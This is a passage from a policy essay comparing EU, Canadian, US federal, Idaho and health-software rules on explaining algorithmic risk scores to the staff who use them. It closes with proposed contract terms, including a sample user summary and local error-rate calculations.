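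A screener could use nearly all of this. But the provider has to describe the input data and the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A provider could argue that a general description of the data is enough, and never list the features. Staff would still not know which facts the score already counts.

The instructions also go to the "deployer", which is the agency, not the employee. Two other articles are meant to get the information to the people who oversee the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and override it. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency might name one senior analyst as the overseer and treat the counselors who see the scores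 as ordinary users. That would be hard to defend where the counselor is the only person who can depart from the score, but the articles do not clearly rule it out.

Trade secrecy should cause fewer disputes here than it did in American courts, because a provider can write adequate instructions without revealing code or weights. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so the threat of a fine may be weakest where an agency built the model itself.

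None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the third annex. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Older systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance. There is no record of compliance yet because the duties have not begun, but an agency could ask its vendor for the instructions now.

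### Canada: training that depends on the impact level

Canada comes closer to requiring disclosure to the employee. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that helps an official decide about a person's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a score shown to an officer who makes the final decision. It also includes simple rule-based systems if they replace or assist judgment. About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, and provincial bodies, which run child protection, are outside the directive.

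The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to train employees well enough to "review, explain and oversee" a system. The specific requirements depend on the impact level from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. There are none at level 1. At level 2 the department must provide documentation on the system's design and functionality. At level 3 employees must also complete training courses, and at level 4 the courses must recur and the department must be able to verify that employees have taken them.

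IRCC's visa-sorting system is at level 2, yet the officers who decide the applications do not know its sorting rules. The department may still be complying, because the 2023 text doesn't specify which employees need the documentation, and IRCC could be giving it only to the officers who help write the rules. The system also dates from 2018, and the directive automatically covers only systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020. But under the scope guide, applying an older system to a new population of clients brings it under the directive. IRCC's system began with applications from China and India, so its expansion probably brought it under the directive.

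The government tried to close the gap about employees in a draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It proposed training for "each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to" these systems. The training would cover how to "use, oversee, explain or maintain" the system, and because of the "or", a department could teach an officer only to operate it and teach somebody else to explain the result. The final wording of June 2025, not the draft, binds departments.

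The same draft would have departments record every human override, complaint, and unexpected effect, and use these records to find and correct problems. Such a rule could have helped Allegheny County's screeners, who for years wrote reasons for their overrides but doubted that anyone read them.

The 2023 directive is firmer on vendor secrecy than the AI Act. A department that licenses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must keep the right to inspect and test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside reviewers, with safeguards against leaks. This would have helped in Arkansas, where the vendor had installed a different formula from the one the state thought it was using. However, these rules give access to auditors and do not help officers while they are working on a case.

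Evidence on compliance with the directive's publication rules is mixed. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, observes that departments are supposed to post their impact assessments on the government's open data portal, and that some have. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 systems in the government's first federal AI Register, released in November 2025. The entries list capabilities, data sources and vendors, but they systematically obscure the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty involved in using the systems. Outsiders therefore can't use the register to check whether staff were trained, either. The study examined register entries and not offices, so it can't show that anyone went untrained.

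### American federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, told agencies to set clear expectations for how employees use AI, particularly in consequential decisions. For uses it defines as high-impact, it also requires testing before deployment, human oversight, and enough training for operators to interpret the output and act on it. Agencies had a year to comply, and a senior official can waive a requirement.

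The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, applies to solicitations issued after October 1, 2025. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, an agency must decide at the outset whether it is buying high-impact AI and, if so, apply suitable testing, oversight and disclosure requirements throughout the purchase. The timing is right, but agencies have a lot of discretion over which requirements are suitable. Neither memorandum lists the facts that the operator must receive, as Article 13 does, so two agencies could buy the same score and tell their staff very different things.

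*The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant shift in federal policy from the Biden administration's caution to rapid adoption. The new policy kept the requirement to train operators. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, sets disclosure terms for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but does not cover conventional risk scores.

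The main public check on compliance is an annual inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial software together, but they must report each high-impact use individually, even if the product is off-the-shelf. That should make a purchased risk score harder to overlook. But an inventory entry is weak evidence of what users were told, because an agency can truthfully report that it trained its operators without teaching them which facts the score includes.

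The memoranda bind only the federal executive branch. They don't apply to courts, states or counties, which use most of the American tools that researchers have studied.

### Idaho: everything is open, but nothing is explained

Idaho has the strongest rule against secrecy. Idaho Statutes' *Pretrial risk assessment tools* lets the public inspect, audit and test all the data and documents used to create or validate a pretrial tool, along with later records of how a court uses and validates it. If a court has considered a score, a party to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind it. No builder or user may claim a trade secret to block the release of records about the tool's creation and validation in a criminal or civil case. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) called Idaho the first state to pass a law specifically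 on this subject, and the law remains in the state's 2026 code.

Idaho's law covers only "pretrial" tools, meaning those used to recommend bail or release conditions. It would not cover a COMPAS score in an Idaho presentence report or the state's care-funding formula, which Idaho had tried to protect as a trade secret. The law would have addressed several of Eric Loomis's complaints if it had applied in Wisconsin and to sentencing.

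The statute also does little for a judge in a bail hearing. It requires access to the underlying material, but not a summary, training or error rates. Defense lawyers with an expert and several weeks could make good use of that material, but a judge with a few minutes would have to depend on one of the parties having analyzed it.

The original bill, Idaho Legislature's *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (2019), would have required the state or a local government to validate a tool as free of bias before using it and to post the validation report on its website. The bill's sponsor wrote in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that he had drawn on suggestions from Rebecca Wexler, the law professor who opposes a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. The enacted law dropped the validation and posting requirements but extended the ban on secrecy claims to civil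 cases.

Losing the bias test may not have mattered much because, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, "free of bias" would have needed a definition before anyone could apply the test. Losing the posted report seems to have mattered more, because a judge could have used it to see how often people with each score had missed court. The statute doesn't require anyone to report on compliance, and it sets no penalty for a court that keeps poor records.

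### Health software: a rule written for the user

The closest precedent for informing frontline staff comes from hospitals. ONC, the federal office that oversees certification of health-record software, issued a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). It set new requirements for software with predictive tools, such as an alert that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in certain Medicare programs, so developers have a strong reason to seek it.

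Since January 2025, this software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplies. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover the tool's developer and funder, its purpose, the patients it suits, and its training data, accuracy, known weaknesses and planned maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says the attributes must be described in plain language and that users must be able to reach them from the software, directly on the screen or through a link.

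This is much closer to what a call screener needs than anything in the AI Act or the Idaho statute. The facts are attached to the tool, so a nurse who doubts an alert doesn't have to find a manual or file a records request. The attributes include uses for which the tool is unsuitable, and whether it uses particular kinds of demographic, social and health assessment data. Knowing the kinds of data helps only partly with double counting, because a nurse can't tell from this whether the tool has used this morning's health assessment.

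Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC decided the rule would not require software to indicate when attributes from another company were unavailable. A user who finds a blank might therefore not know whether that company refused to answer or was never asked. A clinician can also ignore a link, as a Douglas County caseworker ignored the training materials.

ONC is now removing the requirement. The first version of its deregulatory rule, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of 60 certification criteria and, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, "fully" removed the attributes, which ONC calls a model card. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), eliminates only 14 criteria but still removes the model card. It appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 27, with a few provisions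 following on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, the requirement therefore remains formally in force for a few more weeks.

According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC proposed repealing the model card requirement because nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less AI regulation. The first reason is a serious one, since experiments with explanations have been disappointing and a list of 31 attributes is long. But ONC proposed the repeal in 2025, within the requirement's first year, which was hardly enough time to study whether the cards helped clinicians make better decisions, so the lack of evidence would have been a reason to run a trial instead.

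Cost may be another reason, but the savings reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) are for the whole rule, which covers far more than AI. Developers had complained about the work and the short deadlines. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several parts of the final rule but did not single out the model cards. Developers have already had to write plain-language descriptions of their existing tools, so a hospital that wants to keep receiving these descriptions can reasonably ask for them in its next contract.

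### What a buyer can put in the contract

A county that buys a risk score is in much the same position as that hospital. No general rule entitles its screeners to an explanation, so they depend on what the county negotiates.

Public buyers can use existing templates. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies led by the city of San José, publishes a fact sheet on which vendors describe a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, performance, and the conditions in which it works poorly. The coalition also publishes a standard vendor agreement. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version follows the AI Act, so an agency can use it to obtain instructions for use well before December 2027.

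A fact sheet has one practical advantage over a law like Idaho's, which is that someone has to write an answer. The drawback is that the vendor writes it, and a screener learns nothing from an answer like "Performs well across all populations." The answers also need to be part of the contract, or the vendor can change the model a month later and leave the old sheet in circulation.

Small agencies may struggle to get any of this from a large vendor with fixed terms. A shared form helps because the vendor can fill it in once for many customers, and because a refusal is easier to notice. Counties could also buy together. An agency has the most leverage when it is willing to do without the score, and it loses that leverage once it has built the score into its procedures.

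### A minimum package for a risk-score contract

Frontline staff need only a few things from a vendor, and an agency needs a few more so that it can check them.

| Item | What to require | Main cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page user summary | Target, time span, main data used and left out, error rates and known failures | Time to write it and test it on staff | Someone may use the list of failures in a lawsuit |
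| Feature list | Every feature in plain words, without weights | Translating database codes | Competitors could copy the selection |
| Local error rates | Outcomes by score and group, updated every year | Matching scores with later records | Poor local data could make a good model look bad |
| Notice of changes | Warning before a change to the target, features, thresholds or data sources | Briefing staff again | Updates will take longer |
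| Audit access | Inspection of code, weights and data, and recalculation of disputed scores, all in confidence | An examiner's fee | Nobody can undo a leak |

The summary is the only item that every user has to read, so it should be short and specific. For the version of Douglas County's tool that Eiermann and colleagues studied, it might begin like this:

*This score ranks a child's chance of removal from home within two years if we investigate. It uses past child welfare and public benefits records. It does not use today's allegation or the parents' criminal records. Of every 100 children who score 20, about 65 are not removed. If a parent's date of birth is missing, the score may be too low.*

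Those few lines would have corrected the mistake about criminal records that caseworkers made in their meetings, and a competitor couldn't use them to rebuild the model. The fear of lawsuits is more reasonable, since a lawyer could quote the vendor's own list of failures. But a vendor that doesn't disclose a known failure may be in a worse position when somebody finds out.

Vendors have a better case for keeping the feature list confidential, because a list that hundreds of employees hold will probably leak. One compromise is to tell staff only the categories of data the model uses and the important facts it leaves out. The omissions reveal little about how the model works, but they show staff where their own knowledge matters most. The vendor could then show the full list to a few supervisors who have signed a confidentiality agreement and could answer other employees' questions.

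The agency should calculate the local error rates itself or pay somebody other than the vendor to do it. The difficulty is in the numbers. Suppose 100 children a year score 20 and 35 of them enter placement. The standard error is

*√(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.048*,

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 26 to 44 percent. Combining three years narrows the range to roughly 30 to 40 percent. For a group with only 20 such children the range would run from about 14 to 56 percent, which is too wide to guide a decision, and the summary should say so plainly instead of printing a precise figure. A small county may have to pool its results with its neighbors' and state that it has done so.

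If a model predicts events over two years, the agency must wait two years to check it on new cases. Until then the agency can run the model on old referrals, as Douglas County's developers did. It should treat the results with care if they include families it never investigated, because a child whom nobody visited had little chance of removal.

A requirement to give notice of changes is easy to agree to, but it can easily become useless. A vendor that retrains its model every three months could send forty notices in ten years, and staff would soon stop reading them. Canada's scope guide sensibly doesn't count routine retraining as a modification if it has no significant effect on how the system works. A contract could use a similar test, but always count adding or removing a kind of data as a modification. Allegheny County's screeners still believed that public benefits raised a family's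 score years after the county had removed them from the model. Notifying the county's managers would not have corrected that belief, so the notice has to appear on the screen or in the summary that staff see.

Audit access will cost the most and be the hardest to negotiate. The Canadian directive is a good template because it pairs access with safeguards and lets the government choose an outside examiner. An agency should also add a right to have one person's score recalculated after a correction, which Houston's teachers lacked. Vendors are entitled to limits on who sees the code and to damages if it leaks. An agency that can't afford regular audits can reserve the right to one and use it when error rates change or staff report scores that make no sense.

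It is just as important for the contract to state that the agency may give the summary, the error rates and whatever it receives about features to every employee who uses the score. Otherwise a vendor can supply all of this to a manager but mark it confidential, so that screeners never see it. Larimer County's agreement with its developers shows that a county can sign away its staff's access even to a model whose method is public.
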